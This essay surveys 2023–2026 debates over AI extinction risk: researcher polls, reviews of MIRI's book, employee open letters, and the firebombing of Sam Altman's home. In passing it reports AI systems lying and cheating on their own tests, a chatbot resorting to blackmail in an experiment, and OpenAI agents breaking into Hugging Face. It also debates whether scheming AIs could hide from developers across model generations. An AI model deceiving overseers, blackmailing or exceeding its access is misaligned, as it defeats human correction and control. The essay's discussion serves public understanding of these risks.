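Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Almost 40 per cent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers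 in a survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together.

In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 34 per cent of researchers preferred slower progress. In a later survey of 103 researchers, the figure was 40 per cent. This does not show that the events of 2026 increased support for slower progress, because the later survey's margin of error is nearly 10 points either way and the two groups answered different questions.

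The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic were three mathematics professors in Gothenburg, who put the chance between 60 and 80 per cent. Others thought the chance was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Numerical surveys tend to miss this third group, because people who think the question can't be answered may skip it.

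Experts give lesser disasters much higher probabilities than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of the risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and a bad enough cyberattack might cause that loss without killing anyone. Campaigners would therefore be wrong to quote these figures as estimates of extinction risk.

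No representative survey of staff at the leading AI companies seems to exist. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them put the chance of extinction at no less than 10 per cent and another at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says the group includes too many safety team members to be typical.

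Even people who work full time on the dangers of AI are mostly far from certain that it will cause extinction. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### The distance from "everyone dies"

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do little. AI Impacts' published figures limit how many researchers can agree. Suppose a fraction *x* of them answered 90 per cent or more. The mean is lowest if everyone else gave the smallest answer that fits the published shares, which is 25 per cent for the rest of the top 26 per cent, 10 per cent for the next 25 per cent, and zero for the others. The mean would then be

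90*x* + 25(0.26 − *x*) + 10(0.25) = 9 + 65*x*.

The actual mean was 18.2, so *x* can't be more than about 14 per cent. It is probably much smaller, because many of the others must have given more than the minimum. Nearly three-quarters of researchers put the risk below 25 per cent. In September 2026 Soares told Scripps News that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome", and even that milder statement puts the risk well above what most researchers believe.

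The comparison is imperfect because MIRI's claim concerns superintelligence built with methods like today's, whereas AI Impacts asked about future AI in general. A researcher who gave 10 per cent could agree with MIRI completely if she thought there was only an 11 per cent chance of anyone building superintelligence that way (0.11 × 0.90 is about 0.10). Some researchers may think so, since 52 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews poll said that even human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 per cent were confident that present methods were enough. It seems unlikely that many of them also think present methods would be lethal if they worked, but none of these surveys included that question. On the other hand, AI Impacts counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so estimates for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

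A journalist can easily find an expert to contradict "everyone dies". A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent will say she doesn't believe the claim, and readers may think she sees no danger. If the journalist had asked her whether companies should be free to take a one in ten chance of ending humanity's control of its future, she might have sounded like an ally of MIRI.

The same survey strongly supports hedged warnings. On the invented figures used earlier to weigh costs, licensing was worth having if the chance of disaster exceeded 0.1 per cent. Even a respondent less worried than three-quarters of the others put it at around 1 per cent, ten times as high. A halt was worth having only if the chance exceeded 20 per cent, and at least 26 per cent of respondents would put the risk above that. A moderate can truthfully say that about half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey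 saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Saying "researchers" without mentioning the survey would extend the claim to the nine in ten who did not reply.

Her opponents can cite survey figures too. When AI Impacts asked about possible developments over the next 30 years, 83 per cent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. These results are compatible with the others, since a researcher can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry mostly about something else. But they suggest that extinction has low salience among researchers, as AI in general has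 had among voters.

Accepting the risk doesn't commit researchers to a policy. AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent chose slower, and 29 per cent chose the present pace. The share choosing much slower progress rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent, so the halt MIRI wants probably has little more support in the field than MIRI's estimate of the risk does. Field asked his experts when companies should build human-level AI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the answers he offered: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. MIRI's supporters would have to choose "eventually but not soon", because the halt MIRI wants is temporary, and so would many people who think MIRI exaggerates.

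Researchers agree most on the need for more safety research, which 72 per cent of those in the AI Impacts survey wanted. Support for more research does not imply support for licensing or compulsory audits, so moderates can cite the survey on the size of the risk but not as support for the particular rules they want.

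## How technical experts answered the unhedged claim

Surveys show how many researchers reject near-certainty about extinction, but not how they react to people who express it. Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give some idea of their reactions. Several computer scientists and safety researchers recommended the book to the public but rejected the claim in its title. Other researchers dismiss even the milder claim that AI might cause extinction, so a more careful title would probably not have persuaded them.

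### Praise that stops short of the title

In 2008, Scott Aaronson, who later did safety research at OpenAI, and most of his colleagues in computer science thought Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". In his post about the book, Aaronson says he was wrong to wait so long to take them seriously. AI systems now lie in pursuit of a goal and cheat on their own tests, as Yudkowsky said they would, and companies race one another and drop their safety promises.

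He still doubts two parts of the book's case. He isn't sure that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities, as the orthogonality thesis holds. He also suspects that practical obstacles would slow a machine that tried to cover the Earth with copies of itself within days. But he wants everyone to read the book, and he credits his change of mind to "empirical reality, plus superb writing" like Yudkowsky and Soares's.

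This is the clearest case of a technical expert moving towards MIRI's position, though he attributes much of the change to events. He moved only part of the way. He says that campaigners' requests are now well within the Overton window, but his examples are safety and transparency rules and more alignment research, which are what moderates want.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI full time, came closer to accepting the title. In his review, he says he would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. That change would make MIRI's claim a hedged warning, though still a very strong one.

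### The step from "today's methods" to "everyone dies"

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls the first two parts of their book the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience. He would happily recommend the book, though he might tell people to skip the last part, which covers what to do.

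Shlegeris's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's book switches between two claims. He is quite sympathetic to the narrower one, that everyone will die if superintelligence is built with techniques like today's. The broader one is the title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which doesn't mention techniques. To get from the narrower claim to the broader one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that nothing important will change before superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris expects a lot to change. Powerful AI may have been in use for years by then, and researchers may have much more practice at correcting it. He says the book has almost nothing about this.

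The gap can make a large difference to someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence would have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone if built today, but a 20 per cent chance if built after a decade of experience with strong AI. If she thinks the two situations equally likely, she should put the risk at 55 per cent (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20). She accepts MIRI's claim about present methods but still has good reason to reject the title.

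Shlegeris would have fully backed the weaker thesis that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that every reason for hope is flawed, and that AI developers should have to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, which they are not on track to do. A government that accepted this thesis would have grounds for very strict rules. But Shlegeris opposes MIRI's proposal to restrict groups of AI chips, perhaps as few as eight, and thinks incremental measures are more promising.

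MacAskill, who is not a technical researcher, has a different reason for doubting a halt now. In a comment under Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says he wants to slow the period when AI rapidly improves itself, but leans towards thinking that faster progress today is mildly good. He thinks it would alert society sooner, and that the later acceleration would run into a shortage of computing power. He admits that he keeps changing his mind. People who fear the same event can still disagree about whether to slow down this year, so persuading researchers of the danger would not by itself persuade them to support a halt.

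### Does today's evidence count?

Boaz Barak is a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, whose main project Yudkowsky and Soares want stopped. Even so, Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, begins by praising them for being honest about both their fears and the policies they want. He says it is tempting for people who believe AI will kill everyone to hide this and push for regulation on other grounds, and he is glad that Yudkowsky and Soares do not.

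Barak rejects what he calls the "binary" view of AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which contrasts machines that engineers design with AI systems that companies "grow" and nobody understands. He replies that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, which is why people still find security holes in it, yet engineers can shape it and people can use it. He thinks companies control their models far better than parents control their children. He also objects that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked.

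His larger objection concerns partial success. Barak expects AI to improve continuously, so he expects developers to see many failures of growing size, and to be able to learn from each one, before any AI could kill everyone. He finds the book "anti empirical" because he has the impression that no progress on alignment could change its authors' minds, since they would say that all such evidence predates superintelligence and may not hold afterwards.

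Yudkowsky answered in the comments that before superintelligence people can observe their failures and learn from them, but afterwards "failure kills the observer". Even if progress from one period to the other is smooth, a method still has to work in both. A commenter on Barak's post quoted a passage from the book's online supplement that compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A town could make a man named Bob its mock dictator to see whether he abuses power, but the test would reveal little, because the townspeople could still throw him out.

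Barak replied that there would be many Bobs, with one generation of AI doing an intern's work, the next a manager's, and so on, and that each would have to hide its intentions perfectly. His reply depends on whether each generation gives developers a fresh chance to catch the problem. If a scheming AI has a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice in each of five generations, and those chances are independent, it escapes notice in all five only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). But another commenter suggested that AIs above some level of ability might hide reliably. Researchers could then study only the weaker ones, which might be quite unlike those that matter. In the extreme case, an AI that escapes notice once always does, and the figure stays at 70 per cent.

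Barak also asked what evidence from current systems would change his critics' expectations. One commenter who shares MIRI's doubts said there would be more hope if AI models almost never failed tests of safe behaviour that are within their abilities, or if researchers completely understood how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. The commenter added that this would probably not change the overall verdict.

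That answer only partly meets Barak's complaint, which gives some sense of how machine-learning researchers receive the book. They spend their careers running experiments, so they may take "everyone dies" to mean that their experiments can't bear on the question, and resent that more than the gloomy forecast. MIRI's defenders in the discussion called that reading a straw man, because they think people can learn a good deal from today's systems but cannot rehearse the final step. Making that point early would probably help MIRI more with researchers than softening the title would.

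### Old arguments and new models

In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, a writer who says she is not the most qualified person to judge the book, argues that its case is out of date because the basic story goes back to 2005–2008 and the safety field has since moved on. She finds the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense. Like Barak, she argues that humanity will get more than one try if progress is continuous.

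*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book on this point and on how far its case depends on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The exchange is mild, and the defender hopes somebody will point out what he is missing. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, is just as friendly towards the blogger whose hostile review he answered, calling him smart and saying he is clearly arguing in good faith. MIRI does not seem to have driven the people in these disputes out of the conversation.

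The age of the argument can count for or against it. Aaronson was impressed that Yudkowsky described lying and cheating machines long before anyone had built one. Collier thinks that someone writing today should have more to say about the systems companies have built. Both can be right, since a forecast can be partly correct and still leave out much of what researchers have learned since.

Collier's criticism matters for MIRI's standing because other people share it. Shlegeris says Yudkowsky and Soares know little about practical machine learning or the experimental evidence on alignment, and "sometimes come across as blowhards to ML researchers". He gives this as one reason he does not love them as representatives of AI safety. If he is right, the same confidence would cause less trouble coming from someone who could also discuss recent experiments.

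### Researchers who reject the hedged version too

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he disagrees with them about the risk of extinction. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea that AI is an existential threat was "complete B.S.", and he has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that real intelligence needs.

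In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed even the hedged motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be brilliant at reaching its goals yet lack the common sense to understand what people want.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, object to the view of the future behind both the hedged and unhedged warnings. They call AI a "normal technology", more like electricity than a new species, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, so a campaigner who replaced "everyone dies" with "a 20 per cent chance" would still be making a claim they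 reject. They do support some regulation, and a moderate could work with them on rules that make society more resilient if she did not ask them to accept the reasons she finds most important.

These four had publicly explained their views before MIRI's book came out. MIRI's tone may annoy them, but it can't explain why they disagree with Hinton and Bengio, who speak far more cautiously.

### Andrew Ng's complaint

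Ng had earlier complained that large companies use fear to burden their competitors. In the spring of 2026 he made a different objection, to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng (2026) says of people who sincerely fear extinction, "I respect their intellectual honesty, even if I deeply disagree with their position."

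Ng cites a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial. He treats its ranking of messages as a warning to his own side, though campaigners could also take it as advice on what to say. He tells readers to expect a flood of arguments about warfare and data centres. He also says that when he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the person's position is consistent or just whatever will sway the public at the moment.

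MIRI does better on candour than its more tactical allies, because it has said the same alarming thing for years. A group that privately fears extinction but campaigns on water use would confirm Ng's suspicions if he found out. Barak works for an AI company and Ng opposes much AI regulation, yet both give credit for candour. This is some evidence for Soares's claim that people notice when a speaker's stated worry is not the real one.

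Ng's respect may not mean much, though, because he thinks the extinction argument has lost ("fortunately our community beat it back"), and it is easier to be gracious about a message one no longer fears. He also concedes nothing on policy. In the same letter, he supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. His own language is not very careful. He groups lobbyists, politicians and AI companies into a single "anti-AI coalition" and calls what they spread propaganda, which makes it harder for readers to see that some of them are sincere.

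### A letter that asks for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

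The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, mention extinction, or say how likely a loss of control is. These omissions let people with different views sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with one another. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote beside his name of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposes any stop and looks forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences.

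The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, when Willison (2026) named OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Most of the employees who had not signed are not researchers, and many may not have been asked.

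Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about the best available compromise between saying more and getting more people to sign, and that the word "stop" would have lost many signers. This is a well-informed guess, but nobody tested it by circulating a blunter draft to a similar group. The timing also helped, since the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face was about a week old, and some people might have signed a stronger letter that week.

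Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that the outcome isn't guaranteed. Soares thought this was an odd way to say that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or over 90 per cent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was there so that the public would think of hacking while the signatories thought of human extinction.

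Soares, MIRI's president, suggested that the signatories instead write that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He kept "may" and said it freed them to be bold in the rest of the sentence. So he accepts a hedge when suggesting words for other people, but objects to vagueness about which danger they have in mind. Mowshowitz, who defends the letter's ambiguity, would also have preferred Soares's sentence.

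Moderates could say, "There is a real risk that we lose control of AI, and that could mean human extinction." That wording leaves room for doubt, and its strongest word, "extinction," already appears in the one-sentence warning that company heads signed in 2023.

### The September paper

Two months later, more than 20 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They argue that AI systems are taking over the work of building AI, and that once AI can do all of it, a company could in effect add millions of researchers to the few thousand now working at the frontier. Years of progress might then take months or less. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the group urges governments to act.

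The researchers wrote cautiously, calling the evidence "preliminary" and saying an intelligence explosion "could" happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control before a possible 'intelligence explosion'"), they also listed obstacles that might prevent it, including limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns from research. Permanent loss of control of AI is one of three kinds of danger they described, alongside change too fast for society to absorb and a dangerous concentration of power.

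Their proposals are more definite than their predictions. They want auditors inside the leading companies, mandatory reports on how much research AI does, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to interrupt high-stakes experiments. Most people who hear the unhedged message get the reverse, a definite prediction first and an explanation of how a treaty would work only later, if at all.

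Outside the companies, scientists have supported a demand much closer to MIRI's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

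| Text | Prediction | Request |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone | An enforced international halt |
| Future of Life Institute's call (October 2025) | None in the call itself | A ban on superintelligence until science and the public agree |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | A "real risk" that AI outruns human control | Tools for slowing down later |
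| The paper by Hinton, Bengio and others (September 2026) | An intelligence explosion "could" happen, and control might be lost for good | Auditors, reporting and limits on pace |

The second row is the most useful for judging the book's wording. The signatories in that row asked for something nearly as drastic as MIRI does, without saying that everyone will die. A prominent scientist who wants to stop superintelligence can therefore say so publicly without endorsing MIRI's estimate of the risk.

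None of these texts is a good guide to what each signatory privately believes. Several authors have to agree on every sentence, so the most cautious of them tends to set the wording. Hinton, who has put the risk of extinction above 50 per cent, helped write a paper that repeatedly uses "could". Individuals also use cautious language when speaking alone. After Coxon left Anthropic in September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported Paul Christiano's view that there is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Few listeners would connect that phrase with his estimate of about 50 per cent for an unrestrained race.

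### Did blunt warnings drive researchers away?

There is little first-hand evidence that the unhedged claim led technical experts to dismiss the danger. Barak, Shlegeris and Aaronson all reject the claim's certainty, but they still say publicly that they take the danger seriously. Shlegeris's remark about blowhards is the strongest testimony that the claim did put experts off, but he is a safety researcher reporting how his colleagues react. He also lists the chance that the book will put some readers off as a drawback, and says that reading it made him less worried that it had displaced a better book.

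Viemccoy comes closest to being a researcher put off by earlier warnings, and called "Pacing the Frontier" "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable". Viemccoy's reason was that the letter asks the government to do something companies can't do alone, and does not ask companies to stop. This fits the reactions of MacAskill's donor and tlevin's officials, who also seemed to object more to a drastic policy than to a confident prediction.

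Some commenters on Aaronson's post were more hostile. One argued that campaigning for a halt takes credibility and resources from people working on usable alignment methods. Another was already inclined to distrust Yudkowsky because he had put the chance that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory at about 80 per cent. Tenney and colleagues found that an unrelated judgment could damage a witness's credibility in a similar way. Neither commenter gave any sign of being an AI researcher.

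People who write long reviews of a book are also unusual. Researchers who saw the title and dismissed the book left no record. There may be many of them, and they may have dismissed the subject before the book existed. To find them, someone would have to ask a random sample of machine-learning researchers which warnings they have come across, whether they would sign a statement like the 2023 one, and if not, why.

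The July counts can't fill this gap, but they are evidence against the strongest version of the worry. After more than three years of hearing that AI will kill everyone, over 1,300 people at the companies building it signed a public request for the means to slow down. If MIRI had made concern about AI disreputable among researchers, that request would have been hard to organise. This doesn't show that MIRI helped, because the signatories had also watched AI take over more of their own work and break into another company. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 267 did so anonymously. Some employees evidently saw a risk in signing even this mild a letter by name, though this may have more to do with their jobs than with anything Yudkowsky wrote.

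## What happened in politics from 2023 to 2026

Campaigners cite senators who now talk about extinction as proof that blunt warnings work. Their critics cite a firebomb and a rich, organised opposition as evidence of harm. The dates of these events can rule out causes that came later, but they are much less useful for choosing among several earlier causes.

### The TIME article

Yudkowsky's TIME essay appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought the letter asked for too little. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes his prediction that everyone would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI "under present conditions". He still attaches that condition to the prediction.

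Most people remember a different passage, about enforcement. Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree to limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war. He was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and he has denied that he was encouraging individuals to commit violence.

Within a day, a Fox News reporter at the White House read out the essay's line that everyone on Earth would die and asked the press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. That June the investor Marc Andreessen listed "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war" among the restrictions that people worried about AI were demanding. He attributed one man's proposal to a whole camp, which he called a cult. Moderates mostly cited the airstrike proposal to distance themselves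 from it, though tlevin's contacts in Washington sometimes found that a milder idea looked better by comparison.

The essay also drew people into the cause. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who says he knew nothing about AI before he came across it, went on to run a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a moderate organisation, hired him as its director of public engagement but parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after embarrassing clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

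Two months after the essay appeared, the heads of the leading companies signed a one-sentence warning that used the word "extinction". Defenders can cite this, but nobody can separate the essay's effect from those of GPT-4's release on 14 March, the open letter on 22 March and Hinton's departure from Google in early May. The dates do count against the strongest claim of harm, that the essay made AI regulation politically untouchable, because moderates got the warning in May and President Biden's executive order in October. They might have got more if the essay had not mentioned airstrikes, but no record could show that.

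### "Doomers" and the industry's money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who has left his White House post and started his own super PAC, blames "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI.

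The largest of these networks, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on its programme for funding videos and other media about AI risk. At that rate, $75 million would last more than 60 years, although the programme is only one part of the institute's work.

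Blunt warnings don't seem to have provoked this spending. Leading the Future started in August 2025, a few weeks before MIRI's book came out and more than two years after the essay in TIME. A closer trigger was New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety plans and incident reports for the largest AI developers, which the state legislature had passed in June. The network's first announced target was Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored the bill. Bores was asking for roughly what moderates want, so the episode suggests that companies spend against bills that are likely to pass, whatever other campaigners are saying.

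The charge that MIRI supplied the label "doomer" is harder to answer. Opponents can call Bores a doomer in an advertisement without explaining what is wrong with incident reports. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing into both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers either lean into AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention. However, she attributes the polarisation to money on both sides, not to one side's choice of words.

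Association with MIRI has not driven away every respectable ally. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose principles include a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Malo Bourgon of MIRI endorsed it, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Randi Weingarten, the leader of one of the two big teachers' unions; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Steve Bannon; and Ralph Nader. Endorsers did not have to agree that everyone will die, and some may not have noticed MIRI's name on the list. But if MIRI had become untouchable, the institute would have left it off the list or lost other signatures by including it.

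### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belong to Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. In the sworn federal *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) identifies the thrower as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters at about five o'clock, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document. In the first part he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction".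 The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

These are allegations. Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that covers firebombs. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, as SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports. His public defender called the incident "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. By July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for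 treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not pursuing that at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Even a careful official statement could lose its conditions as it spread. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco says his office will treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the aim was to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press story in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes him saying this without that condition.

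Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) put "AI doomer" in its headline. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile that week might have played a part, and added that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

The evidence linking the suspect to the unhedged message is a Substack account in his name that had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The affidavit doesn't mention the book or any campaign group. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord forum about two years before the attack and wrote some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as "ambiguous". He had therefore been interested in AI extinction for well over a year before the book came out, so the book may have strengthened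 his fears but did not start them. Anyone preoccupied with AI extinction in 2026 was also likely to post about the best-known book on the subject, whether or not it had changed his behaviour.

Transformer makes a more serious argument than Lehane's, which is that a radicalised young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. But the same reasoning works without certainty. Someone who counts lives this way and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction expects 1.6 billion deaths (0.20 × 8 billion), which would also seem to outweigh one. If the argument counts against "everyone dies", it also counts against the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, which Altman signed. The better answer in both cases is that killing one executive would not stop his company or its rivals, and would probably make the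 treaty MIRI wants harder to get. A person in a psychotic crisis may not be open to that answer.

Transformer also notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. That is a fair point about how often such violence happens, but comparisons of very rare events are unreliable, since one more attack would change the result.

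Campaigners responded quickly. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said violence had no place in the conversation about AI. Much of the praise for the attack came from people with no tie to either group, who joked on Reddit and Instagram about cocktails and bail funds. Transformer compares them to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. The people making the jokes seem to have been angrier about billionaires than about extinction.

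No bill is known to have failed because of the firebomb. Reuters reported that in September, five months after Lehane's remark, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. The company may have had other reasons, such as wanting one federal law to replace many state ones. Some officials may also have stopped meeting campaigners after April, which would leave no public trace.

### Coxon's post and the weeks after it

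Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's "nearly identical" resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the world was "in peril", drew roughly a million views in two days.

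The three posts differed in severity and in how concrete they were. In the sentence that Lichtenberg quotes, Leike criticised a company's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma's warning was grave but vague. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Coxon's post spread most widely.

A video by Drew Spartz, who covers AI safety on YouTube, offers a cleaner comparison because he changed only its title. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video, about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail, did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper. It then reached 10 million views. YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway, but the story fits the idea that stark words attract attention.

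Neither case shows whether "might" or "will" helps the argument for regulation more. Coxon wrote "could" in the most widely read warning ever on the subject, and Hubinger, who publicly backed him, gave a probability.

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked AI regulation for putting America behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Cruz's remark is the kind of change that Soares said blunt speech would bring about, though it was not a vote for regulation.

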